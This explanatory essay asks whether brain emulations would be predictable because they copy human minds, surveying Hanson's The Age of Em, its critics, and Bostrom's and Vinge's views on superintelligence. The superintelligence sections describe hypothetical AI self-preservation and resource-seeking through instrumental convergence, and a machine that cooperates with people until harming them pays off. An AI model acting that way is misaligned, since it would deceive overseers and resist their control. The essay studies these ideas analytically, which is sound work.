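# Would brain emulations behave predictably because they are copies of human minds?

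## What a brain emulation is, and what predicting one would mean

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would in the same situation. The person whose brain was scanned is called the original. With artificial eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, or a simulated body in a virtual office, an emulation could hold a conversation or do a job. Nobody has built a human emulation. So far the idea appears in neuroscience roadmaps, philosophy, and a small literature on what an economy full of emulations would look like.

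Much of that last literature comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. He outlined an economy of copied minds in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and expanded it into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), "em" being his word for an emulation. Hanson holds that a copy of a person would keep that person's habits and limits, including the need for breaks, sleep and time off, so what economists and psychologists know about human work could be used to forecast the work of emulations. He would not say the same of a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In this debate, the word means a mind that was not copied from a person, so the record of human behaviour offers no direct guide to it.

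Hanson broadly agrees that emulations would behave predictably because they are copies of human minds. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), accepts the technology for the sake of argument but finds Hanson's reasoning from there too loose to trust. Other objections concern whether emulations would resemble ordinary people. Employers might copy very unusual people, the copies might be inexact, or they might change after they are made.

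### Copying without understanding

Hanson compares making a brain emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. One way is to watch the program run, guess how it works, and write a new program that seems to behave the same way. The other is to write an emulator, which is software that makes the new computer act like the old one, and run the original program on it unchanged. To write the emulator, a programmer must understand the old machine but doesn't need to understand the program. A 1980s game run this way keeps its bugs because its code is unchanged.

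In a brain the counterpart of the old machine is the cell. The 1994 essay has researchers identify small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) and find, for each type, a good enough rule for how its state changes. In symbols the rule has the form

s(t + 1) = f(s(t), x(t))

where s(t) is the unit's internal state at one moment, x(t) stands for the signals that reach it from the units it connects to, and f is the rule for units of that type. The rules are general biology and, on this picture, hold for everyone. Whatever makes the brain one person's brain lies in the wiring and the starting states, and the scan is supposed to deliver those wholesale.

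*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the laborious process of building a brain emulation. Instruments first record how neurons fire while the animal is alive. After it dies, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section under a microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and tune the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings.

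No step in this sequence requires anyone to know what a given circuit does, which is why the copy would be human. Engineers who cannot tell which connections hold a woman's fear of heights, or her habit of slowing down after lunch, cannot leave those connections out. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that emulations would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" of evolution, including desires that no longer serve a purpose. For the same reason, he expects engineers to manage only a limited set of tweaks, small changes that improve an emulation without redesigning the mind.

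The inference is incomplete because engineers who don't understand the wiring could still change it by accident, even though they couldn't redesign it deliberately. They would also struggle to tell a copying error from a trait of the original.

Horgan asked how engineers could emulate what scientists cannot explain. Hanson replied that they need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why the brain works at higher levels. That is easier than explaining the mind but still hard, because cells, unlike computers, come without documentation. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, in which 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons,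 but there was no consensus on how fine a level of detail matters. The median respondent gave about a 40 per cent chance that the structure of a well-preserved brain would suffice, even in theory, for a successful emulation.

An emulation in this sense reproduces the causes inside a system, while a simulation only matches its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for prediction because emulations would live in situations that no original ever met. Matching familiar behaviour gives no assurance about what a model will do there, whereas reproducing the inner causes gives some reason to expect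 it to behave as the original would. How closely it does so is its fidelity, which comes in degrees.

### Subjective time, speed and copies

An emulation's speed factor is the time it experiences (subjective time) divided by the time that passes in the outside world (clock time). Because an emulation runs on a computer, its owner can run it faster by buying more hardware. At a speed factor of 1,000, which Hanson takes as typical, an emulation experiences nearly six weeks in one hour of clock time.

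Hanson assumes that hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed. An emulation that runs a thousand times faster would then cost about a thousand times more per clock hour, but it would also experience a thousand times as many subjective hours, so each subjective hour would cost about the same at any speed. This makes the subjective hour the natural unit for comparing an emulation's work with a person's.

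A computer can copy an emulation by saving its complete state at one instant and later loading that state onto other machines. Suppose a firm saves the emulation of a contract lawyer, loads the file onto two machines, and gives one copy a lease and the other a merger agreement. The two copies start with identical memories and habits. After three hours of subjective time, each has experience that the other lacks, and they continue to diverge. All the copies descended from one original form a clan. Hanson calls a short-lived copy a "spur", meaning one that its makers create for a single task or working day and then end or retire.

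### How far the technology has come

No laboratory is close to emulating a human brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025, complete wiring maps at the level of single synapses existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail measured about one cubic millimetre, or about 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording the activity of neurons is even harder. Even in the worm, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings capture only around half of them at once.

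Max Schons, who co-wrote that report, describes the existing models in *Building Brains on a Computer*. A 2024 fruit fly model, built at UC Berkeley from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons, reproduced the brain's response to sugar and single acts of feeding and grooming. Its makers had to silence most of the virtual brain to get this, and the model did not fly, learn or court. In the same year, a group at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The model does not emulate any particular person's brain, because the group inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and cut the number of synapses per neuron to between a tenth and a fifth of the real figure.

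Most forecasts put human brain emulation decades away. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, the median neuroscientist expected an emulation of the worm around 2045, a mouse around 2065 and a human around 2125. Fewer than one in eight of those invited took part, so the dates are a rough guide to opinion in the field. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely sooner, within the next few decades. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts which kind of computer system would be the first capable of subjective experience. The median probability was 15 per cent for a brain simulation and 50 per cent for a machine-learning system. Participants who commented on the timing of emulation thought it was far off and would probably come after human-level AI.

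Hanson assumed the opposite order in *The Age of Em*, where other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models of computing trends now centre on the 2030s for AI that can do most economically valuable work. If those estimates are roughly right, AI may already be doing much of that work when emulations arrive. The order of arrival does not affect how much emulations would resemble people.

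### Four things "predictable" can mean

A person who calls emulations predictable may be claiming any of four things.

- **Individual acts.** What will this one emulation do next? An example is whether the emulated lawyer, at three on Tuesday afternoon, will accept the other side's offer or hold out for more.
- **The spread of acts.** How will the choices of many individuals be distributed? One might ask what share of ten thousand emulations, each of a different original, would give up a tenth of their pay for a longer weekend.
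- **Totals.** What will a large group produce altogether, or on average? An employer might want to know how many pages of contracts its emulations will check per subjective hour over a month.
- **Limits.** What would the system never do, whatever the situation? No unmodified emulation of a human being would read and understand a 300-page book in one subjective minute.

The limit in the last example has to be stated in subjective time. If the book takes six subjective hours, an emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 finishes it in under 22 seconds of clock time, and an observer who watched only the clock would think the emulation had exceeded a human limit. The limit comes from the way human minds work. The host of The Jim Rutt Show, in a conversation with Hanson, attributes much of the human difficulty with reading to a short-term memory that holds about seven spoken items.

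Being able to make one kind of prediction does not mean being able to make the others. A life insurer can forecast next year's deaths among a million customers without knowing whether a particular customer will die. Likewise, a forecast of totals can be accurate while a claim about limits is false. Suppose a firm runs a million emulations, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance on any given day of wrecking its own work on purpose. The firm's output falls by about one part in a million on average, which a manager planning output can ignore. But the chance of at least one act of sabotage that day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, so someone who has promised that emulations never sabotage their work cannot ignore the risk.

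By definition, an emulation does what its original would have done in the same situation, so knowledge of people can predict the emulation only if it could have predicted the original. Being a copy therefore does not by itself make any of the four kinds of forecast possible. It lets us apply what is known about people to the emulation, provided that the original resembles the people psychologists and economists have studied, the copy is close to the original, and it stays close through a life that no human has led.

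Hanson's own writings give reasons to doubt each of these points. He expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. In a 1994 essay, he wrote that models that got details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide, and he warned that rapid copying could cause human values to start evolving again. He still thinks emulations would keep enough of ordinary human nature for standard social science to apply, and that they would seem no stranger to us than we would have seemed to our ancestors.

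## The case that emulations can be predicted as people are

Hanson has made his argument in essays, a book and many talks. Put in order, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. An emulation has the mental habits and style of its original.
2. Brains are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them. Engineers can find useful tweaks, but a tweaked emulation still has a human mind.
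3. Emulations are cheap to copy and compete for work, so most of them will be copies of the most productive people.
4. Social scientists know a good deal about how people behave in general, and about how the most productive people differ from the rest.
5. Therefore the same knowledge gives at least a rough forecast of how emulations would live and work.

The claim about habits follows from the copying process, but the claim about redesign depends on how brains are built. In *Social Science Critics*, Hanson calls the brain a "very large complex legacy system" that evolution never made easy to understand or modify. In his 1994 essay, he writes that evolution itself has mostly left the old parts of the brain alone and wrapped new parts around them.

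In his outline of *The Age of Em*, Hanson allows for a thousand useful tweaks, and for engineers enlarging or shrinking particular brain regions. He expects such changes to weaken some inclinations, such as those toward art, sex or parenting, but thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. In talks he simplifies further and treats an emulation as a black box that its owner can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down but cannot edit. This makes forecasting easier but understates how much emulations could change.

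Hiring illustrates the claim about competition. Today, a firm that needs a thousand contract lawyers has to hire a thousand different people, most of whom are less capable than the best. With emulations, it could hire a thousand copies of the best lawyer.

### From the 1994 essay to the book

Hanson's 1994 essay already contained the claims about copying and limited redesign, but he forecast much less in it. He expected the number of emulations to grow very fast, wages to fall, and lenders to seek out capable people with unusually extreme and pliable values. He said little about personality, and he thought it hard to predict whether emulations would want copies of themselves more or less than people now want children.

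Fifteen years later, in *The economics of brain emulations*, Hanson (2009) complained that technologists foresee particular devices in some detail but then rely on amateur intuitions about society. In *The Age of Em* he tried to replace those intuitions with published research, and by his own count the book makes hundreds of specific forecasts. The revised 2018 paperback added four sections and 42 per cent more citations.

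In a 2023 talk, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson again applied academic consensus and the economics of supply and demand to affordable emulations. In 2026 he gave a talk with the same title as the book at a meeting in Puerto Rico held by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies.

### One field at a time

Hanson starts by assuming that emulations exist and are cheap. For each topic, he applies the simplest standard result that fits, and he moves on when a question gets hard. He assumes competitive markets, light regulation and no concerted effort to prevent the outcome. He skips the upheaval of the transition and describes a settled era, because people who are used to their world behave more predictably. Finally, he combines the results into a single scenario and looks for values that are consistent with one another.

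The typical speed factor of 1,000 shows how results from different fields constrain each other. In the talk Hanson takes a human reaction time of a tenth of a second. Two people in virtual reality notice no lag if a signal can travel between them and back within that time. An emulation at speed factor k reacts k times faster by the clock, so the greatest distance at which it notices no lag is

d = (300,000 km/s × 0.1 s) / 2k = 15,000/k km.

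This is 15 kilometres, about the width of a city, at a factor of 1,000, and 15 metres at a factor of a million. Emulations that want to meet many others therefore have a reason not to run too fast.

Emulations have a reason not to run too slowly, since their training would go out of date during their careers. Hanson expects the economy to double about every month, and jobs to change as it grows. He also thinks minds lose flexibility with experience, which limits a career to about a subjective century. An emulation running 1,000 times as fast as a human would live about 83 subjective years in a calendar month, so it could train once and use the training for most of its career. At 100 times human speed, the same month would be only about eight subjective years, and the emulation's job would change a dozen times during its career.

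The reaction time and the length of a career come from human minds, but the speed of light and the growth rate do not. Checking that the results fit together can expose a contradiction, but not a wrong input that every step shares. For example, if the economy doubled once a year instead of once a month, running at about 100 times human speed would be enough to keep a career's training useful, and the typical emulation might run ten times slower than Hanson says.

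A long chain of forecasts is also unlikely to be right throughout. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* raises the risk of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story more probable than a plain one, even though each added detail can only make it less probable. Hanson concedes this, and according to Fitch's interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand in the book.

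A forecast can be good despite those odds. If 66 independent predictions each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is just under one in a thousand (0.9^66), but about 59 should come true. Hanson's predictions are not independent, however. Many assume that wages fall close to the cost of hardware, and they may fail together if that is wrong.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks critics to judge whether each forecast follows from widely accepted theory once they grant his premises, not whether they think the scenario is likely. A forecast can meet that standard even if emulations never exist or the accepted theory is mistaken. A high score would therefore show that Hanson had applied social science competently, but not that emulations would behave as he says.

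### The worker he predicts

Hanson expects the typical emulation to be about as elite as a billionaire, a head of state or an Olympic gold medallist. It would be smart, conscientious, gritty, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable. It would also tend to be married, religious and an early riser, with a subjective age of 50 or more.

He predicts that emulations will love their work because, he says, the most productive people today tend to be workaholics who are absorbed in their jobs. Employers who copy people for their output would therefore copy that absorption too, even if they never looked for it. He reaches his forecasts about marriage and religion in the same way.

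The strength of such an inference depends on the strength of the correlation. Suppose, for illustration, that a trait has a correlation of 0.2 with productivity and that both follow bell curves. The 300 most productive people out of eight billion would average about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. On the trait, they would be expected to average only 0.2 × 5.5, or 1.1, standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one in eight of them would still fall below the average person. No one has data showing that the correlation holds at that extreme. Hanson calls these predictions weak. They describe the mix of originals, and a single exception among the 300 could be copied into millions of workers.

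Hanson also uses psychologists' findings about ageing to predict how emulations would behave. Today's workers are of all ages because each of them passes through their best years only once. The owner of an emulation could save it at its most productive age and load the same file every morning. If each copy worked for a day and then ended, the workforce would never grow older. Older people tend to be more trusting, agreeable and conscientious than younger ones, and they lie less and commit fewer crimes, so Hanson expects the same of emulations.

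This inference depends on an estimate of the most productive age, not on a correlation between personality and output. Hanson says that age varies by job. In the talk he puts it near 40 or 50 for people today, somewhat lower than the book's figure for emulations.

Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day, or 60 hours over five days and 84 over seven, compared with an average employee's 40-hour week. The hours are long because of who is chosen to be copied. Emulations would still need rest, because nobody knows how to edit that need out. In the talk, an emulation splits off short-lived copies that only work, while the one that carries on to the next day has to rest first.

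### Whether social science can forecast at all

More than 150 readers commented on drafts of the book, and its closing chapter, *Finale*, summarises their complaints. Many saw human behaviour as inscrutable and doubted that social science offers reliable insight. A few were offended by forecasting itself because they thought it denied free will. Others accepted forecasts about people but not about creatures smarter than us.

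The podcast host Nikola Danaylov accused Hanson of passing off libertarian politics as economics. In *Is Social Science Extremist?*, Hanson takes him to mean that nobody can predict an outcome better than chance if it depends on free choices with ethical stakes. Hanson doubts that Danaylov objected to every other such forecast in some ninety interviews about the future. This is a fair reply if Danaylov meant that all such prediction is impossible. But in the passage Hanson quotes, Danaylov makes a narrower complaint, that no social science could justify policies such as giving faster emulations more votes. Someone can agree with that and still predict that such policies will be adopted.

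Henry Farrell, a political scientist, has a more careful objection. He thinks social scientists can identify the forces that limit which futures are possible but cannot predict which one will happen. He also doubts that competition leads quickly to efficient arrangements. He says firms often come to resemble each other because of politics, or because similar firms imitate one another.

In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, Hanson replies by comparing weather with climate. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day months ahead, but a lasting change in conditions, such as rising carbon emissions, shifts the distribution of weather in predictable ways. He adds that his scenario is a point with wide uncertainty around it. This brings his position closer to Farrell's, since Farrell does not deny that some outcomes are more likely than others. But Hanson's reply does not settle how fast competition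 eliminates inefficient practices, and much of his scenario depends on this happening quickly.

Other critics accept social science but doubt that it would apply to emulations. *Social Science Critics* collects several of them. Jonathan Cowie, whose background is in the biological sciences, thinks that findings about living people may not apply to what is in effect machine code. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes that Hanson expects emulations to be more rational than people usually are. He says that if they really are copies of people, they may not want a short life.

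Fortnow's point is awkward for Hanson because it relies on the likeness between emulations and people that Hanson himself asserts. In the talk, Hanson answers that competition would favour people who don't mind. He compares a short-lived copy to someone at a party who has taken a drug and will remember nothing of the evening. That person could think "I am about to die" or "I won't remember this tomorrow", and Hanson expects the second attitude to win because it helps an emulation get along in a competitive world. Here he predicts how emulations would behave from what employers would select, not from what most people would feel.

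J Storrs Hall suspects that the premise that engineers can copy brains but not modify them at will is there for convenience, because he sees this as the only uploading scenario in which all the existing social research can still apply. Hanson replies that most social science applies more widely than that. Economic theory, he says, works reasonably well for very different nations and for people who lived thousands of years ago. Formal economic models also assume selfish, rational agents who never forget anything or make mistakes. If a theory based on agents so unlike us can describe us, he argues, it can plausibly describe emulations too.

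Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is more favourable to the project in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (2017). He welcomes a social scientist's work on a subject that physicists, computer scientists and philosophers have dominated, and regards the scenario as a baseline that others can vary. But he doubts particular steps. For example, the book supports its claim that emulations would gather in cities partly with a press article about the size of Amazon's data centres. Baum allows that emulation cities and data centres may be large for similar reasons, but points out that large data centres don't imply large cities.

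In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replies with an argument from urban economics. Congestion is one of the main limits on city size today, and emulations who meet in virtual reality would hardly add to it, while most of the forces that draw businesses together would remain. This is a better argument than the one Baum criticised, though it supports Hanson's conclusion without defending his citation.

Baum also suspects that Hanson's tastes explain the space he gives to prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, and to combinatorial auctions, in which bidders make offers for bundles of goods. Hanson replies that futurists readily assume better machines and should expect better institutions too. But if emulations think as people do, whatever has slowed the spread of these institutions among people might also slow it among emulations. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on stronger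 competition among emulations to overcome that resistance.

### Which forecasts need a human mind

Hanson's point about alien agents supports his economics more than his psychology. If a theory works for agents who are nothing like people, it should work for emulations whether or not they are like people. A reader commenting on *Social Science Critics* expects economics to describe extraterrestrials but does not expect them to form couples or enjoy leisure as we do.

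Hanson's forecasts divide in the same way. In the talk he says that if factories could cheaply build any kind of robot that could do human jobs, wages would fall to the cost of making the robot. That forecast doesn't assume that the robots have a human psychology. When Caplan objected that everything depends on which people get copied, Hanson listed forecasts that he thought would hold even if he were wrong about personality. They include low wages, large cities and cheaper training, since an employer can train a few workers and copy them many times. These follow mainly from copying and congestion. They are some of his safest predictions, but even if they all came true, they would be little evidence that emulations have a human nature.

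Other forecasts depend heavily on how similar emulations are to people. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, Klein (2016) asked Hanson whether people and machines might work side by side. Hanson replied that very different kinds of workers can each have jobs they do better, but emulations would be so similar to people that they would be close substitutes. He said that if emulations were better at any jobs, they would probably be better at most.

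Baum and Hanson also disagree about whether people could keep their wealth in a world run by emulations. Baum thinks that much smarter, profit-seeking emulations would find ways to trick or threaten people out of it. Hanson replies that some people have always been much smarter than others, and the less smart have usually kept what they owned. This history is relevant only if emulations would treat people roughly as smarter people have treated less smart ones.

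In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, adopted much of Hanson's picture without its detail. His *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* uses the name "digital people" for simulated minds much like emulations. It mostly assumes that they are "just like us" apart from what running on a computer makes possible. Karnofsky likes the idea because it makes it easy to picture what would happen if technology could duplicate minds and control everything they experience. He finds *The Age of Em* overly specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much.

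Karnofsky finds human-like minds a convenient starting point for thinking about the future, but he does not argue that they would be more predictable than other kinds of AI. He expects better prediction to come from experiments. For example, someone curious about meditation could make a copy of themselves, have the copy meditate for several years at high speed, and compare the result with a copy that had not. He also thinks communities of digital people could be unusually stable, because whoever ran their virtual world could program it to return to an earlier state if, say, a new party took power. Such a community would be predictable because someone controlled it, and a controller could do the same with minds that had never been human.

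## Why a superintelligence is thought harder to predict than a person

Hanson's forecasts draw on the record of human behaviour, which may be of little use for predicting a mind that was not copied from a person. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but only because we judge them by how much people usually differ. Under a microscope, their brains would show the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron. Bostrom grants that differences that look small may still greatly affect how a brain works.

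An emulation of Arendt or Hill would start inside the cluster of human minds. Other artificial minds, including those that borrow only a few working principles from the brain, might fall far outside it. Bostrom thinks an AI could be less like us than an alien would be. An alien species would have evolved, so a biologist could guess that its members care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about freeloaders if they live in groups. An AI need not care about any of these.

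### Many goals, similar means

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and his orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

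Bostrom argues that a clever mind need not work out what is worth doing and then want to do it. He borrows a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if some moral truths move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly without that kind of understanding. This defense of the thesis uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at planning, and forecasters need that meaning because skill at planning is what would make such a machine powerful.

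The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Under it, a forecaster who knows only how capable a machine is cannot tell what goal it will pursue. Bostrom describes three ways to learn more. If the designers are competent, the machine will pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a faithful copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though he warns that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even without knowing the final goal, a forecaster can consider what would help with almost any goal.

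A machine that calculates pi will reach more digits if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, gets better at thinking, and has better technology and more resources. The same holds for a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis therefore holds that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A modest final goal may not prevent this. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep recounting them, if no other action served its goal better.

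Instrumental convergence is a prediction about superintelligence, so nobody who accepts it can hold that superintelligence is wholly unpredictable. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five predictions, including an earlier version of the idea by Steve Omohundro. In *So Far*, Caplan accepts instrumental convergence, although he doubts that AI will gain ability very quickly. He agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice", but adds that no creature is, including humans.

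The prediction is loose. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner, or decline to learn more because it can rely on expert advice. An agent that arrives late might find that others already hold all the resources. Even where the thesis applies, we cannot use it to predict specific actions, since a superintelligence could devise plans that would never occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

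Past behaviour would also be a less reliable guide to what a superintelligence will do than to what a person will do. If the pi machine cooperates with people for years because cooperation gets it more digits, Bostrom expects its behaviour to change as soon as it could calculate more by harming them. A person who has dealt honestly with colleagues for twenty years may also cheat when the stakes rise, but habit, affection and conscience often hold people back, and an emulation would inherit whichever of these its original had.

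### Vinge's wall

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a stronger claim in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". He says that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". In his account, greater minds would drive progress at a pace that differs from ours as much as ours differs from that of animals. They might also copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that even the idea of a separate self would stop being useful.

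Vinge distinguishes a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which is better in some deeper way that he finds hard to specify. To show the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog experience.

An unmodified emulation at a speed factor of 1,000 is weakly superhuman in this sense, and Vinge was willing to predict how such minds would behave. He says that a mind thinking a million times faster than its human masters would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be more than 57,000 subjective years, so he was assuming extraordinary stamina, but he was still reasoning from what he knew of human minds. He was most doubtful about predicting strongly superhuman minds.

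In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) reports that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and that 13 did. Their replies appear in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. Hanson's own reply disputes Vinge's comparison, in which humans would understand their successors no better than goldfish understand us. He says goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already have sciences of mind that cover many kinds of mind besides their own. He expects our view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities" rather than end abruptly.

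Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argues in the same collection that a future is predictable to the extent that we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others. For example, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 American presidential election, but the evidence made it very likely. Bostrom adds that Vinge's claim, taken literally, would make it pointless to try to steer events, because nobody could foresee the effect of any choice.

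Vinge claimed less in his reply to critics than in his essay. In the exchange recorded in *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he said only that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He left open what the later world would be like and said he enjoyed speculating about it. Hanson complained that this amounted to saying that big changes would come, and he was right that the weaker claim no longer rules out forecasting. But Hanson's own argument about goldfish has a gap, because someone can understand the general nature of a mind without being able to predict what it will do next.

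### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says that he could not predict the chess moves of the former world champion Garry Kasparov, because if he could, he would play as well as Kasparov. He can still predict that Kasparov will beat an ordinary grandmaster, because he knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it.

The rating system that chess players use shows how precise such a forecast can be. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

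E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In chess, a lead of 100 Elo rating points gives a player an expected score of about 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula does not take openings, style or temperament into account. As the stronger player improves, the result becomes easier to predict, but a weak spectator finds the moves no easier to guess.

Chess is an unusually favourable case, because everyone knows from the rules what counts as winning. In Yudkowsky's second example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. To predict that, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. Most of us would be confident about the friend's intentions because we know a good deal about people who offer lifts. Someone facing a superintelligence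 of unknown origin would have no such experience. If its designers had failed to give it the goal they intended, even they might not know what it was trying to achieve.

Competition offers another way to predict agents without knowing their motives. Hanson uses it to forecast that cheap robots would push wages down. In the 1998 discussion, Bostrom accepts that economic reasoning would predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, but he suspects there might not be several of them. A single superintelligence with no serious rival to undercut its prices would behave much more according to its own goals.

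To predict what an emulation will do, a forecaster can use observations of people, including its original, as well as reasoning from its goals. For example, someone playing an emulated Kasparov could study Kasparov's published games to see which openings he favoured. For a superintelligence that wasn't copied from a person, the forecaster can only reason from its goals and use what its designers know and what people have seen it do.

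This changes which of the four kinds of prediction a forecaster can make. Data about people can be used for a first estimate of how many emulations would trade pay for a longer weekend. No one has a comparable sample of superintelligences, and a forecaster cannot tell how common each goal would be from the range of goals they could have. A first estimate of emulations' total output could multiply what a human worker produces in an hour by the number of subjective hours the emulations work. A forecaster might be confident that a superintelligence would outperform people but have no idea by how much. Individual acts are hard to predict in both cases, but a superintelligence's are harder because its best move may be one that no person would think of.

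An unmodified emulation has the limits of a human mind, whereas Nielsen looks to physics and the theory of computation for the limits of a superintelligence. He thinks even a dominant AI probably could not send signals faster than light. It also could not efficiently solve large cases of Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that mathematicians have proved hard for both ordinary and quantum computers. These limits are firmer than anything in psychology, but they still allow a huge range of behaviour.

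### Are smarter creatures less predictable?

In *Finale*, Hanson responds to readers who doubted that social science could predict the behaviour of creatures smarter than us. He concedes that emulations would be "effectively smarter than us in several ways". But he argues that if these readers were right, social scientists should already be worse at predicting smart people than other people, and worst at predicting people smarter than themselves. He thinks social scientists do not show this pattern.

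Hanson's reply seems right for many purposes. It is persuasive for distributions and totals, which are mostly what social scientists predict. A demographer who could not follow a mathematician's work can still estimate how long mathematicians live, when they marry and how often they change jobs. But the demographer could not predict which theorem a particular mathematician will prove next, because a reliable method for doing so would amount to doing the mathematics.

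This reply may not extend beyond people. Even the most gifted mathematician has a human body, had a human childhood and belongs to the same small cluster of minds as the demographer. Social scientists can also observe thousands of gifted people and correct their estimates. Their success at predicting gifted people is good evidence about emulations that resemble those people, but weak evidence about a mind far outside the cluster, whose level of intelligence and motives may both differ.

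Hanson makes a similar argument about AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He discusses the agency problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to serve your interests instead of their own, and says that economists who study it have not found it to be worse when the agent is smarter. Economists do write contracts for agents whose next step they cannot foresee. But an employer usually relies on courts and on the employee's inability to overpower the firm, and a superintelligence might not be constrained by either. A smart emulation might also evade some of these constraints, but Hanson's comparison with human employees fits an emulation better than it fits a superintelligence.

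He also defends a more abstract model that would cover any mind. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he says that any capable agent will need sensors, memories and some way of choosing what to do. This is plausible, and probably true even of minds quite unlike ours. But the description fits a kind person, a dishonest one and a machine that only counts grains of sand, so a forecaster would learn little from it about which to expect.

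### Fast minds, many minds and better minds

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in Katja Grace's reading group notes *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

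The first form, speed superintelligence, clearly includes fast emulations. In a passage reproduced in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls an emulation on fast hardware the simplest example and says that at 10,000 times human speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At Hanson's typical factor of 1,000, a thesis that took four subjective years would take about 35 hours of clock time. An emulation can therefore be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense while keeping an ordinary human mind.

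If a firm ran a million such copies for one day of clock time, each would live about 2.7 subjective years, and together they would live about 2.7 million. Whether they would amount to a collective superintelligence depends on how well they worked together. In Grace's example, a person sped up tenfold would look up a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once might be only a little quicker than one. Groups do better when a problem divides into parts that members can solve and check separately, and when members know different things. Copies of a single lawyer could train in different fields but would share the same aptitudes, so a million copies drawn from several hundred people would probably make a stronger group.

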